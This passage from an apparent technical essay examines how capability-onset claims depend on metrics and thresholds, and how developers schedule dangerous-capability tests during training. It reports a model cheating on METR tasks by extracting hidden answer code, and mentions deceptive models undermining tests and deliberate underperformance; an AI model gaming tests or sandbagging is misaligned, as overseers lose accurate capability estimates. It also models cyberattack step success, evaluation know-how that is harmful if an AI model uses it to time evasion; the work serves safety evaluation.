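In the invented run from earlier, the per-token error is (t/1000)^(−0.5) from step 1,000 onwards, and we assume accuracy is zero before that. The claim being tested is that the model learned to give correct five-token answers. This table shows the onset step for two metrics, five detection rules and two x-axes, with very closely spaced checkpoints and no noise.

| Rule | Exact match, linear axis | Exact match, log axis | Per-token accuracy, either axis |
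| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reaches 10% | 7,300 | 7,300 | 1,200 |
| First reaches 50% | 59,700 | 59,700 | 4,000 |
| First reaches 90% | 2.3 million | 2.3 million | 100,000 |
| Break point | 2,000 | 4,400 | 1,000 |
| Steepest point | 5,400 | 25,000 | 1,000 |

To include seeds, suppose two further runs follow the same formula with 700 or 1,500 in place of 1,000. Every onset in the table is then multiplied by 0.7 or 1.5. The effect of each choice is:

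| Choice varied | Held fixed | Latest onset ÷ earliest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold, 10% to 90% | Exact match | 313 |
| Threshold, 10% to 90% | Per-token accuracy | 81 |
| Metric | 10% threshold | 6 |
| Metric | 90% threshold | 23 |
| X-axis | Any fixed threshold | 1 |
| X-axis | Exact match, steepest point | 4.6 |
| Seed | Any rule | 2.1 |

The choice of threshold affects the estimated onset most, and the choice of x-axis affects it only under rules based on the shape of the curve. A fair summary is that exact match reached 10% at step 7,300, 50% at about step 59,700, and 90% at step 2.3 million. If the run had stopped at step 143,000, as Pythia's did, exact match would have reached only 65%, and the 90% onset would be reported as "later than step 143,000".

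A threshold set relative to the final score is riskier than a fixed one because it depends on when training stops. The model reaches half of its final exact-match score at step 24,400 if the run ends at step 143,000, but at step 40,600 if it continues to step 1,000,000. The onset moves by 16,200 steps even though the earlier checkpoints are the same.

### Suddenness, timing and order

Whether a change is sudden depends on the width of the rise, which is a separate question from when it happens. One measure of width is the step at which the score reaches 90% divided by the step at which it reaches 10%. In the example this ratio is 313, so the rise is gradual by this measure. But on a linear axis ending at step 2.3 million, exact match reaches 50% within the first 2.6% of the axis, which could easily be mistaken for an early jump.

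When a rise is steep, changing the threshold barely moves the estimated onset. A narrow range of onsets across thresholds is therefore evidence of a sudden change, provided that the range is also narrow for a continuous metric and within single runs. It also helps to compare the result with a null model, such as a simulated run that improves smoothly but has the same checkpoint spacing and number of test questions. If the detection rule often finds equally sharp jumps in the simulated runs, the observed jump is weak evidence. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology*, apply a similar standard to changes in how a model's skills are organized. They call such a change a candidate for emergence only after robustness tests, null-model comparisons and independent tests of behaviour.

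A claim about when a capability emerges can be sound even if the change is gradual, as long as it includes the metric, the threshold, and a margin of error for differences between seeds and gaps between checkpoints. Raising the threshold can only move the first crossing later or leave it where it is. A model can lose a skill after acquiring it, so the report should also state whether the score stayed above the threshold.

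We can claim that one event came before another without knowing exactly when either happened. Any x-axis that increases throughout training keeps two threshold crossings in the same order, but changing the metric or threshold can reverse that order. Suppose skill A is the five-token task above, and skill B is a one-token task with an error of (t/10,000)^(−0.5).

| Metric and threshold | Skill A | Skill B | First |
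| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match, 10% | 7,300 | 12,300 | A |
| Exact match, 50% | 59,700 | 40,000 | B |
| Exact match, 90% | 2.3 million | 1 million | B |
| Per-token accuracy, 50% | 4,000 | 40,000 | A |

The model is always better at the individual tokens of A, but it becomes reliable at B first because B's answers are shorter. If two events are measured with different metrics, as attention and grammar were in the BERT runs, a shared threshold has no special meaning, so the grid should vary the two thresholds separately.

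The onsets of A and B should also be compared within each run. If some seeds learn everything late, the two onsets can overlap across seeds even when A comes first in every run.

### Scoring choices in METR's time horizons

One real example is the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a human expert. Time horizons are used to compare released models, not checkpoints of one run, but like onset claims, they depend on a threshold.

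Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fit an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate on tasks of different lengths. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the horizon at reliability p is

horizon(p) = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). A flatter curve puts the two horizons further apart.

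Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures come from a set of 170 tasks, which METR (2026) later expanded to 228. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, a difference of about 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months and the two trends are parallel, models will reach any given horizon at 80% reliability about 14 months later than at 50%. With the 207-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured for 2019 to 2025, the delay is about 23 months.

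Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80% reliability, almost the same as at 50%, which supports the assumption of parallel trends. But their 80% horizons were only four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.5 set a record at 50% while scoring about the same as older models at 80%. For this model, the threshold affects whether there seems to have been an advance, as well as its date.

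Other choices had smaller effects. In a March analysis of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) tried a range of reasonable curve fits, and the 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. At a four-month doubling time, that is a little over two months of progress. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, or about three months of progress. The largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction, was which tasks happened to be in the test.

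METR also found that improving a model's results on short tasks can lower its estimated time horizon. When it changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which raised the estimate for long tasks.

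How METR counted cheating had a much larger effect on the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it tested in June (METR, 2026). In some attempts, the model exploited flaws in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities to conclude that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research.

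Trends can be more stable than the individual measurements behind them. An unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, so Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single horizon. *Think Fast* (2026) found a similarly stable trend for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Leaving out any one model or benchmark changed the doubling time little. Adding longer tasks shortened it by about 50 days, to 319, but the confidence interval ran from 155 to 612 days. An estimate can vary little across these choices and still be imprecise, so the report also needs to give the sampling error.

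### Fixing the detection rule in advance

A researcher who tries many rules and reports only the most striking result may mistake noise for a jump. If 20 independent rules each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Rules applied to the same curve aren't independent, so the chance would usually be lower, but it could still be well above 5%.

Preregistration guards against this. Before looking at the scores, the researcher publishes the test questions, prompt, metric, threshold, x-axis, detection rule, checkpoints and seeds. The plan should also specify what to do if a run never reaches the threshold, or if a score crosses it once and falls back. For tests of AI agents, it should include a rule for counting cheating. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which is a reason, independent of the result, to lead with the 11.3-hour figure.

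*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out that a preregistered analysis still reflects only one of many possible sets of decisions. In the worked example, preregistering a 50% threshold would stop a researcher from choosing step 59,700 as the onset after seeing the curve, but it wouldn't show that a 10% threshold puts the onset at step 7,300. The plan should therefore include the whole grid and identify one combination as the main result.

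A preregistered rule can also turn out to be unsuitable, for example if the plan was to use the midpoint of a fitted curve but accuracy rises in two separate jumps. The researcher should still report the planned result and label any replacement as exploratory.

Preregistration is less useful for public checkpoints whose scores the researcher has already seen. A better test is to choose the rule using some seeds and then apply it to others that nobody has scored yet. This still tests the rule on only one family of models.

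### The risk of a grid that is too large

A sensitivity analysis can make almost any result look fragile if it includes enough poor choices. Someone who needs fully correct five-token answers has a good reason to use exact match with a high threshold. The break point on a linear axis comes at step 2,000, when the model gets only 0.2% of answers right, so it is a poor guide to when the model becomes useful to that person. Including it widens the range of onset estimates but gives no reason to doubt the 50% onset.

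A large grid can also make a result look more certain than it is. Adding ten more x-axes that increase throughout training would repeat every threshold onset ten times, raising the share of combinations that agree without adding any evidence. That share therefore shouldn't be read as the probability that the claim is true.

Political scientists have had a similar dispute over Ganslmeier and Vlandas's analysis of 3.6 billion specifications, which seemed to show that research in their field lacks robustness. *IPMAN* distinguishes focusing on the spread of the estimates from focusing on the specifications that produce them, and reports that scholars tend to favour the second. For an onset, that means giving more weight to the table of effects than to the overall range.

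*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends including only analyses whose causal assumptions someone is prepared to defend. When it applied this rule to three well-known multiverse analyses, one finding of fragility remained and another was reversed. In the third case, the instability came from specifications that the assumptions didn't permit.

Restricting the grid gives researchers another chance to remove inconvenient results, so they should explain any restriction before computing onsets. They can also report results for an option they consider inferior and explain its flaws. Kwa and colleagues, for example, reported horizons from continuous scoring but argued that it overstates recent models' abilities, because averaging half marks on a task is usually easier than matching human performance half the time.

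## Scheduling dangerous-capability evaluations during training

A dangerous-capability evaluation is useful only if it detects the skill before the model is good enough at it to cause harm. It can fail to do so if the schedule follows an x-axis that leaves long stretches of the run untested, or if the score counts only complete successes and so stays at zero while the model makes partial progress.

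Developers can wait until training has finished to test for some dangers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on AI developers' practices, notes that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release. Other dangers can arise while the model is still in training. A model that can act on its own might do something unexpected even in a controlled setting, a deceptive model could undermine the tests themselves, and a sophisticated attacker could steal the weights before release.

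### What the current rules say about timing

Anthropic now sets its deadlines mostly by the calendar and by deployment. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic finds that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish. None of these deadlines applies to a model still in training and not yet in use. Anthropic may well test such a model, but the policy doesn't specify when in the training run to do so.

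OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High capabilities, and during development as well for Critical ones. The timing rules in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), apply mainly to new or updated deployments. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will also choose "an appropriate checkpoint during development" to assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models regulated under Californian and EU law, also applies to released models and some that the company uses internally.

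In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a stricter rule for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the optimizer makes successful behaviour more likely. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to documentation that amounts to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) covers those later stages, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to external use.

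Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in the version 3.0 that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, requires a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions need another if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. To find out whether they do, DeepMind runs capability tests, which the end of a pre-training or post-training run may trigger. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training is everything after it.)

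The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a schedule for the whole run. Companies that sign it run lighter tests at trigger points, which may be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access or the compute used to run the model. They do a full assessment at least before putting the model on the market, and update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. But the Code lets developers decide how far apart the trigger points are, so one company could test at every doubling of compute and another only at the end of each stage.

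Smaller differences between companies also affect timing. Microsoft runs a first round of tests during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and repeats them at least every six months. Meta starts by testing a first checkpoint. Magic, which builds coding models, made its full set of tests conditional on a model scoring above 50% on a coding benchmark at the end of a training run, so a late jump in that score would also delay the safety tests.

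| Trigger | Where tests fall | Weak point in reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Evenly on a log axis, so far apart late in a run | A little compute can add a lot of skill |
| Calendar time | At fixed dates | A short run can fit between two dates |
| Stage of development | Between stages | A skill can appear in the middle of a stage |
| Benchmark score | When the score passes a level | An all-or-nothing score may rise late |
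| Deployment | After training | Some dangers arise before deployment |

OpenAI's rule avoids part of the problem with stages because it applies to continuing a run as well as starting one. How much this helps depends on how often OpenAI has to pause a run and ask for permission to continue.

### Effective compute as a trigger

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic used a different x-axis. Its policy called for a comprehensive assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other techniques had accumulated. Similarly, the AI Safety Framework of Naver, a South Korean technology company, aims to evaluate systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, and uses the amount of compute as an indicator of performance.

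Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. In Anthropic's example, three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient give a ninefold increase. If that happened every year, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would come first. If effective compute rose 81-fold a year, the fourfold limit would come first, after less than four months. Unlike a fixed schedule, a rule that combines the two limits therefore makes evaluations more frequent when effective compute grows quickly.

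Testing at every fourfold rise in compute works less well within a single run. These tests are evenly spaced on a log axis, so in a run of 64,000 steps that use equal compute, they might fall at steps 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000. Three-quarters of the training happens between the last two tests. Anthropic measured the increase from the last model it had assessed, which can leave an even larger gap. A new run that uses five times the effective compute of that model reaches the fourfold mark 80% of the way through, and a run that uses three times as much never reaches it.

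Reinforcement learning makes the compute axis less informative. If a model uses 100 units of compute in pre-training and 20 in reinforcement learning, total compute rises by a factor of only 1.2 during reinforcement learning, although the model may have learned to use software tools or carry out long tasks. Total compute would not reach four times the pre-training amount until reinforcement learning had used 300 units. Counting compute from the start of reinforcement learning would bring tests scheduled by compute growth closer together, but would require someone to decide where the count begins.

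In principle, effective compute can account for this: a developer could estimate how much extra pre-training would have produced the same improvement, and count that. Anthropic's earlier policy defined the fourfold increase in terms of performance on automated tests in risky areas, which resembles this approach. But the policy measured improvements from fine-tuning in calendar months, because the company had no metric for their effect.

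Step counts aren't a good substitute. In reinforcement learning, each step includes generating the attempts that the model learns from, so the compute per step depends on how long the attempts are. If they grow from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens during a run, a late step uses about ten times as much compute as an early one. Loss on ordinary text doesn't help much either, because this stage trains the model to succeed at tasks rather than to predict text. A developer is better off scheduling tests by the model's score on tasks related to the dangerous capability, with a limit on the number of steps or days between tests.

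One of Anthropic's current thresholds also depends on the x-axis. The company will consider AI research automated if the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Its example is effective compute rising 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold, which is a doubling on a log scale. The threshold is therefore a change in slope when progress is plotted against calendar time. Spending more on computers could steepen that slope without changing the slope against compute, so Anthropic excludes increases that come from compute or headcount. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

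### A worked schedule

In a hypothetical ten-step task, such as a simplified cyberattack, the model has to get every step right. Each fourfold rise in compute halves the error rate per step, and errors at different steps are independent. The success rate for the whole task is therefore the per-step success rate raised to the tenth power, as under exact-match grading. The developer runs 20 attempts at each test.

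| Test | Compute | Per-step success | Task success | Expected successes in 20 | Chance of no success in 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.1 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% | 11% | 2.1 | 10% |
| 3 | 16 | 90% | 35% | 7.0 | 0.02% |
| 4 | 64 | 95% | 60% | 12.0 | almost 0 |

The first test will most likely have no successes. In about 9% of cases, the first two tests both have none and the third has around seven, which looks like a sudden jump.

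To score individual steps, the tester sets up the correct result of the earlier steps and asks the model to do the next one. Twenty attempts at each of ten steps give 200 results. If these are independent, the standard error at the first test is about 3.5 percentage points, so the estimate will usually lie between 53% and 67%. The developer can see that the model does well on most of the steps, though they can't yet say when it will complete the whole task.

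Now suppose the developer considers a task success of 50% dangerous, which corresponds to a per-step success of 93.3%. In a run of 64,000 training steps that each use the same amount of compute, with the first test at step 1,000, the model reaches this level at about step 35,700. If the developer takes no action after the third test, at step 16,000, training continues for about 28,300 steps beyond the danger level before the fourth test detects it.

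The tests also take time. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated comparisons with earlier models take days, while tests of whether a model can overcome the main obstacles to causing harm take from a few days to a couple of weeks. If the example run lasts 60 days, the third test begins on day 15 and the model becomes dangerous on day 33. If training continues during a two-week test, the result arrives on day 29, which leaves about four days to respond. Pausing the run during the test would avoid this, but the run would be idle for two weeks.

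### The safety buffer each metric needs

A safety buffer is the margin between the score that triggers action and the score judged dangerous. It has to cover everything the model could learn between one test and the response to the next. Let G be the factor by which compute can grow in that time, and let e be the per-step error at the dangerous level, which is 6.7% in the example. Since the error falls with the square root of compute, the model had an error of √G · e at the earlier test. The developer should therefore act at

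per-step score = 1 − √G · e

task score = (1 − √G · e)¹⁰

G equals the spacing of the tests if training stops as soon as each test begins, and is larger if training continues through the test and the response.

| Growth in compute to cover | Act at this task score | Buffer below 50% | Act at this per-step score | Buffer below 93.3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 37% | 13 points | 90.5% | 2.8 points |
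| 4 times | 24% | 26 points | 86.6% | 6.7 points |
| 6 times | 17% | 33 points | 83.6% | 9.7 points |
| 16 times | 4.4% | 46 points | 73.2% | 20.1 points |

Each row describes the same amount of protection measured in two ways. Copying a buffer in points from one metric to the other would be a mistake, because ten points allow for a 6.2-fold rise in compute on the per-step score but only a 1.7-fold rise on the task score, which is less than the spacing between two tests.

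The buffer also depends on which score counts as dangerous, and 50% may be much too high. At the first test the model succeeds 0.6% of the time, but someone who could make 100 independent attempts, without being caught after a failure, would have a 45% chance of at least one success. If the dangerous level is 10%, a fourfold buffer requires action at a task success rate of 0.5%. At that rate, 20 attempts would all fail 90% of the time, and evaluators would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a success. The corresponding per-step success rate is 59%, which evaluators can measure to within a few percentage points from 200 step results. If a capability is dangerous even at a low success rate, full completion is nearly useless as a trigger unless evaluators can easily run hundreds of attempts.

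Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in compute, which avoids the choice between percentage points on different metrics. But the developer still needs to know what score a model with a sixth of the compute would get. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that it didn't design its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because it couldn't confidently predict one with the techniques available. The company relied on observation and rough forecasts instead, and in October 2024 it replaced the sixfold figure with a general requirement to estimate how further scaling would affect results.

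In the worked example, the task success at which the developer must act depends heavily on the forecast. If a fourfold rise in compute cut the per-step error to a quarter instead of a half, the developer would have to act at 4.4% rather than 24% to get the same fourfold protection. Anthropic thought the missing buffer posed minimal risk at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

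#### Allowing for noise

The developer can't apply an action level of 24% directly to 20 attempts, because a model whose true rate is 24% will score below it about half the time. To catch such a model with at least 95% probability, the developer has to act on as few as two successes out of 20. Under that rule, the developer would also act at the second test in 65% of runs, one test earlier than necessary.

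Using step scores from the same number of attempts, the developer would act once 165 of the 200 steps were correct. This threshold has about the same chance of catching a model at the action level, but it triggers too early at the second test only about one time in five. Partial scores therefore raise fewer false alarms when the steps are equally hard and their errors are independent, because each attempt supplies ten pieces of evidence. The objection that partial scores raise more false alarms is stronger when one step is much harder than the rest.

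### Steps reached and attacks finished

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a practice network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps. A later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

A score that counts only full completions would not distinguish Opus 4.6 from a model that fails at the first step, but the average number of steps completed shows that it got much of the way through. Here partial credit gave a warning one model earlier, but both models had finished training, so the result doesn't show how either improved during training.

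The average is less informative about how close Opus 4.6 was to finishing. A model that always gets stuck on the seventeenth step averages 16 steps, and so does one that finishes half its attempts and fails on the first step in the other half. If every step were equally hard and each attempt ended at the first failure, an average of 16 would mean a per-step success rate of about 95% and a finishing rate of about 21%. At that rate, a model would have only about a 9% chance of finishing none of ten attempts. A model that averages 16 steps and never finishes has therefore probably faced a few steps that are much harder than the others.

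A tester should therefore report how far each attempt got and where it stopped, along with the average. If most attempts stop at the same step, the tester should next test that step, starting from a network on which the tester has already completed the earlier ones. This can distinguish a model that fails the step in all 20 attempts from one that succeeds twice, even if both score zero on the full attack.

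Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true finishing rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 65%. If the true rate had been 10%, there would have been a 35% chance of seeing no complete attack in ten attempts, and the first success might not have appeared until a later model.

### Getting a warning earlier

Step scores can do more than trigger an alarm, since they can also set the date of the next test. In the example, the compute left before the dangerous level is

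(current per-step error / dangerous per-step error)²

This is 36 times the compute used by the first test, 8.9 times that used by the second and 2.2 times that used by the third. Waiting for compute to quadruple before testing again is safe after the first two tests but not after the third. A developer who used the scores to schedule the fourth test would run it before compute had grown 2.2-fold, which in the 60-day run means before day 33 instead of on day 60.

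The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers have begun to explore tasks with graduated difficulty and partial credit for this purpose. It is cautious about using benchmarks as early indicators because nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark improvement means for real-world ability. A large departure from the usual pattern can still justify a closer look, as can an unexpectedly low score, which may come from a faulty test or a model deliberately underperforming.

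#### Fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint

A tester can briefly train a copy of a checkpoint and test the copy to check whether the original fails only because it can't follow the instructions or refuses to help. Anthropic's 2025 policy set basic fine-tuning for instruction following, tool use and fewer refusals as a minimum, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Microsoft goes further and includes fine-tuning on the capability being tested.

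In the worked example, suppose that this extra training halves the per-step error. At the second test, the fine-tuned copy succeeds at 90% of steps and 35% of tasks. The original model doesn't reach those rates until the third test, so the warning comes one fourfold interval earlier. Baherwani and colleagues' success in moving later attention patterns into an earlier Pythia checkpoint gives some reason to expect this, but a ten-step attack may depend on more missing parts.

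The fine-tuning may teach the skill instead of revealing it. Testers can check by giving the same training to an earlier checkpoint or a weaker model. If that model improves just as much, the result reflects the training examples more than anything particular to the checkpoint being tested. This distinction matters less for scheduling than for a scientific claim about when the capability emerged. If a few hours of training are enough to make a model dangerous, the developer needs to know this wherever the skill came from, because anyone who steals the weights could do the same training.

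A failed attempt to bring out the skill proves less than a successful one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any single attempt as a lower bound on what the model may do later. Developers also get better at bringing out the skill, which makes scores from the same run harder to compare. If the tester uses a better prompt at the third test than at the second, the score can rise even if the checkpoint hasn't improved. Retesting the saved earlier checkpoint with the new prompt separates the effect of the prompt from the effect of training.

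#### Forecasts from smaller models

A developer can also train smaller models first and extrapolate from them. Unlike testing during the full run, this lets the developer assess the risk before a dangerous checkpoint exists. OpenAI did something close to this in August 2026. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, from Help Net Security, reports that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it did smaller-scale training and tested the models' behaviour and its safeguards. At the time, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that month that it had also paused many other jobs involving Astra until they could move to more secure systems.

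Such forecasts are imprecise even under ideal conditions. Suppose two small models are at the first two points of the worked schedule, with measured per-step errors of 40% and 20% from 200 step results each. Extending the trend gives the correct error at the fourth point, 5%, and a task success of 60%. But extrapolation magnifies the sampling error in the two measurements, so the 95% range for task success is about 27% to 81%, which is too wide to show whether the large model will be above or below the 50% danger level. If the same two models were scored on full completion, they would typically have zero and two successes out of 20, from which almost no forecast is possible.

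This range assumes the trend is a power law and continues unchanged. Most of the tasks Lourie and colleagues examined showed no such regular trend, and differences between seeds add to the uncertainty. A small model that rarely succeeds at the task also can't show how the large one will respond to reinforcement learning, because it has little success to reinforce. I would use a forecast from small models to decide how early to run the first test, but not to replace that test.

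### The cost of testing often

Testing at every doubling of compute instead of every fourfold increase raises the number of tests needed over a 64-fold rise from four to seven. It also raises the action level in the example from a task success rate of 24% to 37%, so the developer can let the model get closer to the dangerous level before acting.

Testing more often can also make each test worse. Anthropic extended its interval from three months to six in October 2024 because teams were prioritizing frequent evaluations over thorough ones and had little time to improve their methods. Its last round under the old rule was three days late, and Anthropic says the extra days helped its staff bring out the models' abilities. The same review found that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. A rushed test that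 underestimates the model by one fourfold interval uses up the entire buffer that the shorter spacing was meant to reduce.

This is a good reason to run automated step scores and benchmarks on many checkpoints and save tests that need experts or human volunteers until the automated results approach a preset level. The EU Code and Microsoft's framework both have this structure. In the worked example, a developer might score 200 individual task steps every 5% of the run and begin the two-week test once per-step success passed 75%. It reaches that level at about training step 2,600 of 64,000, so the developer would start the full test at the first scheduled check, at step 3,200.

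That example also shows the weakness of even spacing. At 5% intervals, compute has more than tripled since step 1,000 by the time of the first check. A workable schedule needs log spacing early in the run and a maximum number of steps or days between tests later on. Saving extra checkpoints also helps, because the developer can go back and test them after a worrying result, although the model will have trained further by then.

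Tests that take little compute detect only the problems their designers thought to include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that existing tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Running those tests more often wouldn't have caught the failures sooner. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and restored limited access.

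### When a partial score raises a false alarm

A model might complete nine steps of a ten-step attack every time and always fail the tenth. Its average per-step score is 90%, above the action level of 86.6%, but its chance of completing the attack is zero. If the developer pauses training because of the average, the pause may last weeks without protecting anyone. After a few such false alarms, developers may start to ignore them.

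Looking at the steps separately deals with much of this. In the example, the weakest step limits success on the whole task, so a model that always fails it can't finish alone, however well it does on the others. A sensible rule for pausing might require both a high average and some success on the hardest step. But a model can learn the missing step quickly, as the jumps in the Pythia and BERT runs show, and this one would then go from never completing the attack to completing it often. The developer therefore still needs to watch that step closely, even while deciding not to pause.

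The alarm may also be more justified than it looks. Most attackers would step in if a model was failing at one step that they could do themselves. The Frontier Model Forum raises the related possibility of combining two models with opposite strengths, so that each gets past an obstacle that stops the other. Full completion by one unaided model is the right measure of the danger from a model acting on its own, but for misuse by a skilled person, the model's success on nine steps may matter more than its failure on the tenth.

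How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the developer does in response to an alarm. If the response is a closer test of the same checkpoint, a false alarm takes up a few days of expert time. Stopping a large training run is far more disruptive, so the developer should want some evidence of complete success, or of success on every step, before doing so. The developer should decide how to respond to each score before the run begins, because under commercial pressure it can always find a reason to dismiss a partial score later.
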